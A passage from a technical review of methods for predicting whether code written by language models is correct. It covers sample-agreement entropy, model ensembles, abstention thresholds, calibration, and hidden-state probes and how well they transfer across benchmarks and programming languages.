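None of these refinements helps when every sample contains the same error. Wei and colleagues measured how often this happens by sampling six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem, using Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Among problems with at least three wrong programs, five or six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure fell to 6% when three of the six programs came from each model.

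Ensemble semantic entropy pools the programs from two models before computing the entropy. It equals the average entropy of the separate models plus a term for the disagreement between them. If two models each repeat a different mistake, both have an entropy of 0, but the pooled entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If they repeat the same mistake, the pooled entropy is also 0.

The table shows how this affects abstention on LiveCodeBench, with twelve programs per problem in total. Wei and colleagues capped the share of wrong programs the system could accept at 5% or 10% and measured the share of correct programs it accepted. The cap is a share of all wrong programs, so it is not the selective risk. Each cell gives the result for one model, then for the pair.

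| Model and partner | Correct programs accepted, 5% limit | Correct programs accepted, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B | 39.6% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B with Qwen3-8B | 18.0% → 48.9% | 36.0% → 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% → 60.4% | 80.8% → 87.5% |

The pairs do better throughout, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each used alone, the share of correct programs accepted almost exactly doubles between the two limits. That would happen if the figures lay on a straight line between accepting nothing and accepting only programs with an entropy of 0. No threshold is stricter than 0, so if more than 10% of the wrong programs have an entropy of 0, no real threshold can meet either limit.

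Wei and colleagues' headline 53.4% improvement in accuracy has a related problem. It is a relative gain for Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose accuracy at accepting or rejecting programs rose from 40.9% to 62.6% at the 10% limit. But a system that accepts 77.4% of correct programs and rejects 90% of wrong ones must have an accuracy between 77.4% and 90%, so the accuracy and the acceptance rates can't describe the same threshold.

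Correlations with correctness improved less. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had −0.74. Pairing gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave −0.71, compared with −0.60 and −0.67 for the two models alone. Pairing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on similar public code could make the same mistake, such as treating "even digits" as "even integers". Wei and colleagues tested only contest problems, so their results don't show whether models' errors differ as much on other tasks.

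### Results across benchmarks and languages

*Using Semantic Distance* has the widest range of tests. The table gives the AUROC of DSDE for GPT-4o-mini.

| Tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, all problems | 0.844 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy / medium / hard | 0.796 / 0.752 / 0.829 |
| MBPP | 0.752 |
| HumanEval-X in Python / Java / C++ | 0.757 / 0.745 / 0.804 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.668 |
| LiveCodeBench, temperature 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.779 / 0.844 / 0.853 |

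The AUROC for all LiveCodeBench problems is higher than for any single difficulty level, so some of it comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. For Claude Opus 4.5 on easy problems, the AUROC was 0.48, but the model solved 95% of them, which leaves few failures to rank. A low temperature, which makes sampling less random, makes the programs more alike and hides some of the disagreement the score depends on.

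HumanEval-X has the same problems in every language, and the results changed little between languages. Functional entropy's scores fell much more, from 0.83–0.86 to 0.63–0.70, when Bouchard and colleagues went from LiveCodeBench in Python to MultiPL-E in Java. The Java problems are translations of MBPP, and DSDE also did worse on MBPP than on LiveCodeBench even though the language was the same, so the change of problems may explain much of the drop. On LiveSQLBench, a set of 270 database queries, functional entropy scored between 0.67 and 0.84.

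Many BigCodeBench tasks allow several valid outputs or involve random operations, so two correct programs can give different results. Someone had to recognise that grouping programs by exact output would fail here. *Using Semantic Distance* instead groups them by which requirements of the specification they satisfy. The lower AUROC of 0.668 reflects both the new tasks and the new grouping rule.

Ren and colleagues tested eight models on HumanEval, 200 MBPP tasks, 200 translation tasks from CodeNet and the 40 repair tasks of QuixBugs. Code-MUE's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.90 on MBPP but 0.54 to 0.82 on QuixBugs. These figures measure how well it predicts whether at least one of 100 samples passes, which doesn't establish that any particular program is correct. The study's correlations with the pass rate, as strong as −0.99, are partly automatic, because if 99 of 100 programs are correct, they will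 mostly behave alike.

*Code Is More Than Text* measures agreement before the model writes any code, by having it write ten plans in plain language and scoring how closely their steps match. The full method adds token entropy and the share of the model's own tests that one program passes. Averaged over five open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the combination had an AUROC of 0.776 on four Python benchmarks, compared with 0.696 for the best existing method. Agreement among the plans contributed little in the one published breakdown, for Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, where leaving out the plans lowered the AUROC by 0.009 and leaving out the tests lowered it by 0.131. The paper's experiments in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript include neither the plans nor the model's own tests, so they don't show whether the combination works in those languages.

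### Samples, inputs and running time

Sampling is usually the slowest step. With 100 programs and 20 inputs per task, generating the programs took 93% of Code-MUE's running time, and executing them took well under 1%. Using 25 programs cut the total time by about 60% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.765, but with five programs the AUROC fell to 0.635. Functional entropy needed fewer samples, as its AUROC with five extra samples was mostly within 0.02 of its AUROC with ten.

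A judging model adds as many as 55 comparisons per task with ten extra samples, or 15 with five. For GPT-4o on SQL, ten samples cost $0.41 per task and judging them costs at most $0.016. Judging costs more than sampling when the model generating the code is cheap. Ten Python samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.005, while judging them costs between $0.01 and $0.05.

Semantic distance took about 5.7 seconds per LiveCodeBench task with ten programs and ten inputs. With three of each, it took about 2 seconds, and the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.783.

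Methods that run the programs also need suitable inputs. In its main experiments, *Using Semantic Distance* creates them by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, which a new project might not have. When the system instead generated inputs from the function's signature and description, the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.804 to 0.723 in C++. Ren and colleagues combine standard edge cases, such as zero and the empty list, with inputs that a model writes. With either approach, if no input triggers a bug, the method groups the faulty program with correct ones, which makes the model look more certain than it should.

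### Does a threshold carry over?

A score can rank programs well on several benchmarks and still need a different threshold on each. The table separately lists the tasks each study used to test its score and how it set a threshold.

| Study | Tested the score on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Using Semantic Distance* | Four benchmarks, three languages | Set on part of LiveCodeBench, tested on the rest |
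| Wei and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | Set to meet error limits on LiveCodeBench |
| Sharma and David | LiveCodeBench | Set from the distribution of entropies |
| Ren and colleagues | Four benchmarks | None |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Three benchmarks, each in a different language | None |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Four Python benchmarks | None |

None of these studies set a threshold on one benchmark and tested it on another. *Code Is More Than Text* couldn't do so without changing its method, because it converts each signal to a rank within the test set. A program's score then depends on which other programs are in the set.

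*Using Semantic Distance* comes closest to testing abstention. Its threshold for GPT-4o-mini was meant to accept at most 5% of wrong programs, but accepted 6.4% on held-out LiveCodeBench tasks. Given the reported accuracy of 74.5% and pass rate of 49%, this implies that the system accepted about 55% of correct programs. It therefore accepted about 30% of all programs (its coverage), and about 11% of those were wrong (its selective risk). If it accepted the same shares of correct and wrong programs on tasks with a 20% pass rate, its selective risk would rise to about 32%.

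The acceptance rates could change too. Bouchard and colleagues provide the best available evidence on this, because they convert functional entropy to a 0-to-1 scale the same way on every benchmark, without fitting anything to the results. The table shows how well the converted score works as a probability of correctness. The skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores and pass rates.

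| Model | ECE in Python / Java / SQL | Brier skill score in Python / Java / SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 / 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.19 / −0.14 / −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.11 | −0.27 / −0.10 / 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.34 / −0.09 / 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 / 0.20 / 0.07 | 0.39 / −0.03 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.01 / 0.11 |

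For GPT-4o-mini, the agreement score was a good estimate of a program's chance of passing on LiveCodeBench, but on the Java problems it was slightly worse than using the overall pass rate as the estimate for every program. The same level of agreement evidently corresponded to different chances of passing on the two benchmarks, even though the score was not fitted to either.

A small change in the threshold, or an equal shift in the scores, can greatly change the pass rate of accepted programs. Wei and colleagues also built a system that accepts a program from two cheaper models or passes the task to a larger one. Its score combines agreement among programs and the share that pass a few public tests. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 let the cheaper models handle 81% of tasks instead of 70%, but the pass rate of the accepted programs fell from 92% to 82%. By these figures, only about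 18% of the additional programs were correct.

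## Do correctness probes on hidden states transfer to new tasks?

A probe learns from programs with known test results, so it may rely on cues, such as prompt length, that predict correctness only on the training tasks.

### Building a probe

Klassert built probes for four open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-20b, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. The procedure had five steps.

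1. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response.
2. Klassert ran the benchmark's tests to label each program as passing or failing, and discarded responses without a program.
3. The model then read each prompt and response again in a single pass while Klassert recorded the hidden states, because the software used for fast generation doesn't expose them. The second pass gives slightly different token probabilities, so the recorded states are close copies of the original ones.
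4. Klassert took the final layer's hidden state at one of four tokens: the first or last token of the response, or the first or last token of the code. Two more inputs joined the first and last states of the response or of the code, which makes six inputs in all.
5. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, learned to predict the test result from the input. Klassert used 60% of the problems for training, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for testing.

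The type of classifier mattered little. Small neural networks came within 0.02 AUROC of the trees, and networks that took the states of all the code tokens in order as input gave no consistent improvement.

Without any shift, the probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the last code token had an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier skill score of 0.46 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.68 and 0.10 on BigCodeBench. Probing the state at the first response token, before the model had written any code, still gave an AUROC of 0.86 on LiveCodeBench. Much of the signal there is therefore probably about the problem rather than the program.

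### From one benchmark to another

Klassert trained each probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other. The table compares these probes with ones trained on the target benchmark, using BigCodeBench's short "Instruct" prompts. Each figure is the AUROC for the best of the six inputs.

| Model | Tested on BigCodeBench: trained there → trained on LiveCodeBench | Tested on LiveCodeBench: trained there → trained on BigCodeBench |
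|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.74 |

Moving the probes to BigCodeBench lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.12, and moving them to LiveCodeBench lowered it by 0.08 to 0.13. LiveCodeBench is easier to predict for any probe, which could also explain the high scores there that Klassert takes as a sign that probes trained on harder tasks generalise well to easier ones. Qwen3-Coder's probe kept about 80% of its margin above an AUROC of 0.5 in both directions. The other three kept 50% to 62% on BigCodeBench and 64% to 69% on LiveCodeBench.

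Some of the loss comes from the prompt format. Klassert also wrote longer "Fusion" prompts for BigCodeBench, which add worked examples and follow LiveCodeBench's template. With these prompts, the average loss was about a third smaller in both directions. The tasks and tests were the same, although the models solved more tasks with the longer prompts.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Klassert chose the best input for each transfer by its score on the target test set instead of on the source tasks. In six of the 16 transfers, counting both prompt formats, the input that scored highest on the source also scored highest on the target. In the other ten, choosing on the source would have given a lower AUROC, but Klassert reports only the best input's score, so the size of the difference is unknown. The probes trained on the target benchmark benefit from the same kind of selection,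 which partly cancels the bias in the transfer losses.

Klassert also reports one case, for Qwen3-Coder, in which a probe trained on LiveCodeBench beat a probe trained on the Fusion prompts by 0.006 when tested on the Fusion prompts. However, this compares the best of six inputs for the transferred probe with the best of four for the other. When both probes are given all six inputs to choose from, the transferred probe does 0.017 worse.

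### New libraries and random positions

To test the milder shift between library domains, Klassert trained probes on the BigCodeBench tasks that don't use libraries from a given domain, such as cryptography, and tested them on the tasks that do. For each model, the average drop across the seven domains was below 0.022, counting any gain as zero. Individual results ranged from a drop of 0.049 to a gain of 0.085.

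The shift is small partly because the domains overlap. The average BigCodeBench task draws on about 1.9 domains, so many held-out tasks also call libraries from domains the probe has seen. The baseline is also rough, because Klassert compares the score on the held-out domain with a score on a mixture of all domains. A held-out domain where correctness is easy to predict can therefore make a transfer look like an improvement, which may explain why Nemotron's probes gained 0.022 on average.

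Holding out a domain also changes the amount of training data. Computation libraries appear in 63% of tasks, so holding them out leaves about 30% of the benchmark for training, half the usual share. The smaller training set alone could explain the losses of about 0.03 for three models in that domain. Cryptography appears in only 5% of tasks, or about 57, so its AUROC is uncertain. The results support a small average loss, but they are not enough to rank the domains.

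Klassert's last test used randomly chosen tokens for both training and testing the probes. When the tokens could come from anywhere between the start of the code and the end of the response, Qwen3-Coder's AUROC fell from about 0.90 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.68 to 0.58 on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss-20b on BigCodeBench, it fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Information about correctness is therefore present at many positions, at least on LiveCodeBench. The experiment doesn't show that a probe trained at one position works at another, because the training and test tokens came from the same range.

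### Correctness as a direction

A simpler kind of probe uses a single direction in the space of hidden states. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, fitted such directions for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. They paired a correct and an incorrect program for each task and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then centred these differences around their mean and found the direction v along which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis. A new program with hidden state h gets the score

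s = h · v

The sign of v is set so that correct programs tend to score higher, and the layer is chosen using a validation set. The score can rank programs but is not a probability.

In the main test, the team used the score to pick BigCodeBench's reference solution out of four programs. The other three were failed attempts by other language models, and picking at random succeeded on 27.5% of tasks. In a second test, the team used the directions to choose among ten programs that each model had written itself. They fitted the directions on BigCodeBench itself, on MBPP+ and on a small set of tasks written by a Llama model. The table lists these three sources in that order and gives the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks on which the chosen program was correct.

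| Model | Picking the reference solution: BigCodeBench / MBPP+ / synthetic | Picking from its own programs: BigCodeBench / MBPP+ / synthetic | Own programs, picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1 / 47.8 / 33.0 | 1.4 / 3.8 / 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.4 / 40.2 / 12.2 | 4.9 / 7.1 / 5.2 | 5.7 |
| CodeLlama | 50.3 / 25.8 / 22.2 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.7 | 1.6 |
| OpenCoder | 56.3 / 29.5 / 30.5 | 6.8 / 8.2 / 8.4 | 7.6 |

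For all four models, fitting on BigCodeBench gave the best results in the first test but did worse than random choice in the second. Success rates in the second test are low because it uses only tasks that three much larger models had failed. Few of the differences in that test are statistically significant, and for Mistral the gap between 1.4% and 3.5% is about eight tasks. Still, a direction that measured correctness should have helped in both tests.

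The difference may come from who wrote the programs. In the first test, the correct program always comes from the benchmark and the wrong ones always come from language models, so a direction can succeed by detecting the benchmark's style. That cue is missing when one model wrote all the programs. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also raise this possibility, and suggest that a model's internal signal may be more consistent on programs it wrote itself.

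A transferred direction can do worse than random choice. On HumanEval, selecting programs with Qwen2.5-Coder's direction from MBPP+ gave a correct program for 28.1% of tasks, when random choice would have succeeded on 64.5%. The direction from the synthetic tasks reached 85.1%, the same as the direction fitted on HumanEval itself. A user could not have determined from the source data which of the two transferred directions to trust.

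Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues see a trade-off between specialising and generalising. They think fitting on the target benchmark exploits its details, which raises accuracy but makes the result unstable, while fitting on other data captures more general features. The loss of accuracy in the first test is real, but the evidence that outside data gives a more stable direction is weak. It comes from repeating that test on ten splits of BigCodeBench, where the spread in Mistral's accuracy was ±10.6 points with directions fitted on BigCodeBench and ±0.8 with directions fitted on MBPP+. But they averaged four fits on MBPP+ before computing the smaller figure, which hides much of the instability.

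### How much depends on the way the direction is fitted

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested 576 combinations of settings on the same four models. They varied the prompt, the fitting data, the method of finding the direction, and whether they read the last token or averaged over the whole response. When they reran the original set-up, the two spreads for Mistral were similar, at ±4.5 and ±3.6 points. Directions fitted on BigCodeBench were also 8 to 17 points less accurate than in 2025, probably because the team assembled the prompts differently.

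Only one choice was better on both benchmarks. Subtracting the mean hidden state of the incorrect programs from the mean of the correct ones generally worked better than principal component analysis:

v = mean(h of correct programs) − mean(h of incorrect programs)

A likely reason is that the original method centres the differences, which subtracts this vector. If every correct program differed from its incorrect partner in the same way, centring would reduce every difference to zero.

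The best way to read the hidden state depended on the benchmark. With neutral prompts and the mean-difference method, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging.

Averaged over all settings, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52% with directions fitted there to 35% with directions fitted on MBPP+ and 22% with directions fitted on the synthetic tasks. Guessing gives 25%. On HumanEval, accuracy fell only from 50% to 43% with MBPP+ and 42% with the synthetic tasks. Part of the loss comes from picking the wrong layer. For the mean-difference method, fitting on MBPP+ instead of BigCodeBench lowered accuracy by 21.5 points when the team chose the layer on the fitting source, as a user without target labels would have to, but by 12.4 points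 when they used the best layer for the test tasks.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant differences between the paired programs. They took correct solutions and introduced one small fault into each, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and kept only the versions that failed the tests. A direction fitted on these pairs should reflect mainly the fault.

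These directions reached 83.3% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. But when they were used to pick the reference solution out of real failed attempts, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on such attempts. The gap on HumanEval was small, at 47.6% against 52.8%. Using BigCodeBench labels to choose the layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the failure.

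Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. The authorship explanation would also account for this result, since a damaged copy keeps the style of the original. But accuracy stayed at 19.0% even after they added pairs in which a language model had rewritten the faulty program, which counts against this explanation because the rewrites should have restored the style cue. The rewrites may have been too close to the originals to resemble real attempts, though. Repeating the test on programs that all come from one model would help settle the question, but the 2026 study didn't do this.

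### Which shifts cost the most ranking ability

The table gives each loss as a share of the ranking ability above chance, so that the shifts can be compared. For example, a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of half, because chance is 0.50. The first three rows use Klassert's AUROCs and the rest use accuracies from the 2026 study of directions, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

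| Source → target | Share of above-chance ranking lost |
|---|---|
| Six library domains → the seventh | None to 13% |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 20–36% |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 19–50% |
| Single-fault pairs → HumanEval | 19% |
| MBPP+ → HumanEval | 28% |
| Synthetic tasks → HumanEval | 32% |
| MBPP+ → BigCodeBench | 63% |
| Synthetic tasks or single-fault pairs → BigCodeBench | All |

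Probes lost little performance on new libraries within the same benchmark, but more on a different benchmark. The loss was greatest when probes trained on simple or artificial examples were tested on BigCodeBench's library tasks. All these figures are for Python, and the last five rows are for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Calibration on unfamiliar datasets

Klassert gives only AUROCs for the transfers, so the calibration of those probes on new tasks is unknown. It could be poor, because pass rates differ between tasks. Nemotron often used up its 4,000 tokens on LiveCodeBench before finishing a program, and Klassert discarded those responses. Of the remaining programs, 87.5% passed, compared with 43.7% on BigCodeBench with the short prompts. If a probe trained on LiveCodeBench kept giving an average score of 0.875 on BigCodeBench, its ECE would be at least 0.44, however well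 it ranked the programs. For Qwen3-Coder, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.11.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measured both ranking and calibration for single lines instead of whole programs. They collected programs that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, which contains functions from popular GitHub projects. When a program failed, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. A line counted as wrong if the repair edited it.

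The probe uses the hidden states of a separate reader model, so it also works for a closed model like GPT-4o. It compresses each token's hidden state to 32 numbers and takes the maximum of each across the tokens in a line. A logistic regression converts these maximums into a probability that the line is correct. The table shows the results with a reader model of 0.5 billion parameters. In the first row, the training and test programs came from all four datasets. In the other rows, the probe was tested on a dataset left out of its training. The table gives each skill score before and after Platt scaling, which uses labels from the test dataset.

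| Tested on | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: skill score | Qwen2.5-Coder: AUROC | Qwen2.5-Coder: skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, mixed | 0.76 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.55 | −0.47 → 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.07 → 0.08 |
| MBPP+ | 0.67 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.72 | −0.07 → 0.14 |
| RepoCod | 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.04 |

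Both measures were worse on every unseen dataset. They differed most clearly for Qwen2.5-Coder on LiveCodeBench, where the AUROC was still 0.72 but the probabilities had an ECE of 0.22 and were worse than always predicting the share of correct lines. Rescaling the probabilities raised the skill score to 0.14, so the probe's outputs were still informative but poorly scaled. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, rescaling could only raise the skill score to zero, because the ranking was almost random.

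The first row overstates how much the shift reduces the probe's skill. Lines from RepoCod are wrong far more often than lines from HumanEval+, so a probe tested on the mixture gains skill just by recognising the dataset. It loses that advantage when the test set has a single source. The right comparison would be a probe trained on all four datasets and tested on each one separately, but Gros and Devanbu don't report that result.

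A larger reader model, with 7 billion parameters, ranked lines slightly better on the mixture, but its unscaled skill score for GPT-4o's programs was negative on all four unseen datasets. On RepoCod, agreement with five extra samples worked better than either probe. Its skill score was slightly negative before rescaling, and 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-Coder after.

The most distant transfer was from code to ordinary text. Gros and Devanbu applied the small probe trained on GPT-4o's programs to 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of true and false statements by language models on various subjects. It ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.72, although some of that may come from telling easy subjects from hard ones. Its probabilities were too high even after rescaling on code. Rescaling again with HaluBench labels gave a skill score of 0.07.

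## Which signals survive best when compared on the same shifts?

The studies so far tested their signals on different models, tasks and shifts, so comparing their AUROCs cannot show which signal holds up best. Campos and colleagues removed most of these differences by computing six predictors on the same programs under the same shifts.

The team used two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then judged its own programs. For the benchmark shift, the team fitted each predictor on LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench and tested it on the other. For the language shift, they had the models solve 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, then fitted each predictor on one language and tested it on another, covering all six combinations. They kept all programs for a problem, in every language, on the same side of the split.

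In the judging pass, the model takes a problem and a program and outputs a single token, Yes or No, to indicate whether the program is correct. gpt-oss normally reasons first, but the team made it answer immediately. Every predictor in the table except EigenScore and LAT uses the judging pass.

| Predictor | What it reads | Needs labelled programs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the answer token | No |
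| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states across several samples | No |
| Probe | The whole hidden state | Yes |
| LAT | Position of the hidden state along one direction | Yes |
| Value probe | Six numbers computed from the hidden state | Yes |
| Counterfactual simulation | What those six numbers do to other judgements | Yes |

LAT (linear artificial tomography) is the principal-component method Ribeiro and Devanbu used to find correctness directions. It still uses its original prompt because switching to the judging pass did not improve it.

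Campos and colleagues use these predictors to predict whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. Anyone who lets a model review its own code needs to know when to trust its verdict, because both models are mediocre at judging code. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs they accept and the share of incorrect ones they reject, ranged from 57% to 74%. Confidence is the probability of "Yes" when predicting whether the program passes, and the probability of whichever answer the model gave when predicting whether the verdict is right.

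### Locating the verdict inside the model

An ordinary probe can learn any pattern in the hidden state that correlates with correctness on the source tasks, including patterns that don't affect the model's answer. Causal localisation looks for the part of the state that determines the answer, in the hope that this part means the same thing when the tasks change.

Campos and colleagues compare the method to using a debugger. A programmer runs a program on two inputs and pauses both runs at the same line. She copies one variable's value from the second run into the first and lets the first run continue. If the first run now produces the output expected from the second, that variable controls the output.

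A language model has no named variables, and a judgement about correctness may be spread over many of the numbers in a hidden state. Training therefore has to find which combination to copy. With h_b for the state of a base example and h_s for the state of a source example, usually from a different problem, the copying step is

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The columns of R are six perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies along these directions and drops the rest. If a state had only three numbers and R picked out the first, copying from (−3, 4, 7) into (2, 5, 1) would give (−3, 5, 1). The model then runs its remaining layers on the new state.

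Training adjusts R until the model gives the source example's verdict on the base example. The team used only programs that the model had judged correctly, so that its verdict matched the test result. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's six numbers into 16 fixed base examples and measures how consistently the model's answers on those examples change to match the program's verdict. This takes 16 extra passes per program. The copied numbers should change the answers if they clearly encode a verdict, but not if they are ambiguous.

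Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduced both predictors in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* and tested them mainly on Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds, and the shifts changed the currency format or added typos. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten shifted tasks. The causal methods suited tasks with known solution steps, such as the price comparison. No such steps are known for reviewing code, so Campos and colleagues locate only the final Yes-or-No variable.

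### Is the program correct?

The table gives each predictor's AUROC for program correctness, first when fitted and tested on the same language and then when tested on a different one.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 → 0.799 | 0.760 → 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.820 → 0.710 |
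| Value probe | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

Confidence barely changes between the two averages, largely because they are nearly the same measurement. Both cover the same three target languages, and the only adjustable part of confidence is a temperature. A signal with no fitted parts can't get worse because a fit fails to transfer, but it can still work much better on some tasks than on others. For example, Qwen3-Coder's confidence has an AUROC of 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and 0.65 on BigCodeBench.

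A signal can also drop a lot and still be the better choice. Qwen3-Coder's probe fell by 0.088 but still scored higher than confidence (0.790 against 0.755), although the difference is not statistically significant. LAT and the two causal predictors were significantly better than confidence, by 0.044 to 0.054. The gpt-oss probe fell by 0.166 to the level of confidence, and no trained predictor was significantly better than confidence for that model.

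The causal predictors had no clear advantage here. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe averaged 0.011 above LAT, but it was 0.010 behind when Campos and colleagues compared it with the best non-causal predictor for each pair of languages. Both gaps are too small to interpret. For gpt-oss, the value probe was significantly behind the best non-causal predictor for each pair, by 0.068.

Letting gpt-oss reason before judging worked about as well as any of these methods. On 498 programs from the language sets, reasoning raised the AUROC of its "Yes" probability from 0.68 to 0.73. The best transferred predictor scored slightly lower, at 0.710, but it was tested on a different selection of programs and used much less compute.

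The next table shows the benchmark shift. Each cell gives two AUROCs, the first with the predictor fitted on the benchmark named in the column and the second with it fitted on the other benchmark.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.648 → 0.650 | 0.815 → 0.815 | 0.646 → 0.648 | 0.723 → 0.721 |
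| Probe | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.844 → 0.697 | 0.649 → 0.575 | 0.793 → 0.690 |
| LAT | 0.590 → 0.580 | 0.844 → 0.731 | 0.608 → 0.618 | 0.767 → 0.676 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.635 → 0.644 | 0.839 → 0.813 | 0.652 → 0.647 | 0.780 → 0.724 |
| Value probe | 0.664 → 0.642 | 0.838 → 0.815 | 0.652 → 0.638 | 0.803 → 0.712 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that program correctness transfers between benchmarks. The transferred predictors do stay well above chance, but the best of them beats confidence by no more than 0.006 in any of the four columns. Labelled programs from another benchmark therefore added almost nothing to what a single Yes-or-No question already provided.

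The plain probe did noticeably worse here than in Klassert's earlier transfer experiments, where Qwen3-Coder's probe kept an AUROC of 0.82 when moved from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench. Those probes used the model's states from when it generated the code instead of from the judging pass, and the 0.82 is for the best of six inputs, selected by their results on LiveCodeBench. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

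### Is the verdict right?

Predicting whether the verdict is right was harder to transfer. The language columns give the AUROC before and after the shift, and the benchmark columns give it only after.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, language | Qwen3-Coder, to BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder, to LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss, language | gpt-oss, to BigCodeBench | gpt-oss, to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
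| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| Probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.808 → 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| Value probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

Causal localisation helped only for Qwen3-Coder under language shift. The value probe beat the best non-causal predictor for each language pair by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of ±0.021, and it was ahead in all three partitions of the data. This comparison favours the non-causal predictors, because the best one was picked separately for each pair. Counterfactual simulation had the same average lead but varied more between partitions.

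The gain depends on which six directions the method finds. Value probes fitted on six random directions at the same layer reached only 0.48 to 0.61 under language shift, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions. Copying the six numbers into other examples gave no improvement over reading them directly, so the 16 extra passes are unnecessary. Finding the directions still takes several GPU hours per layer.

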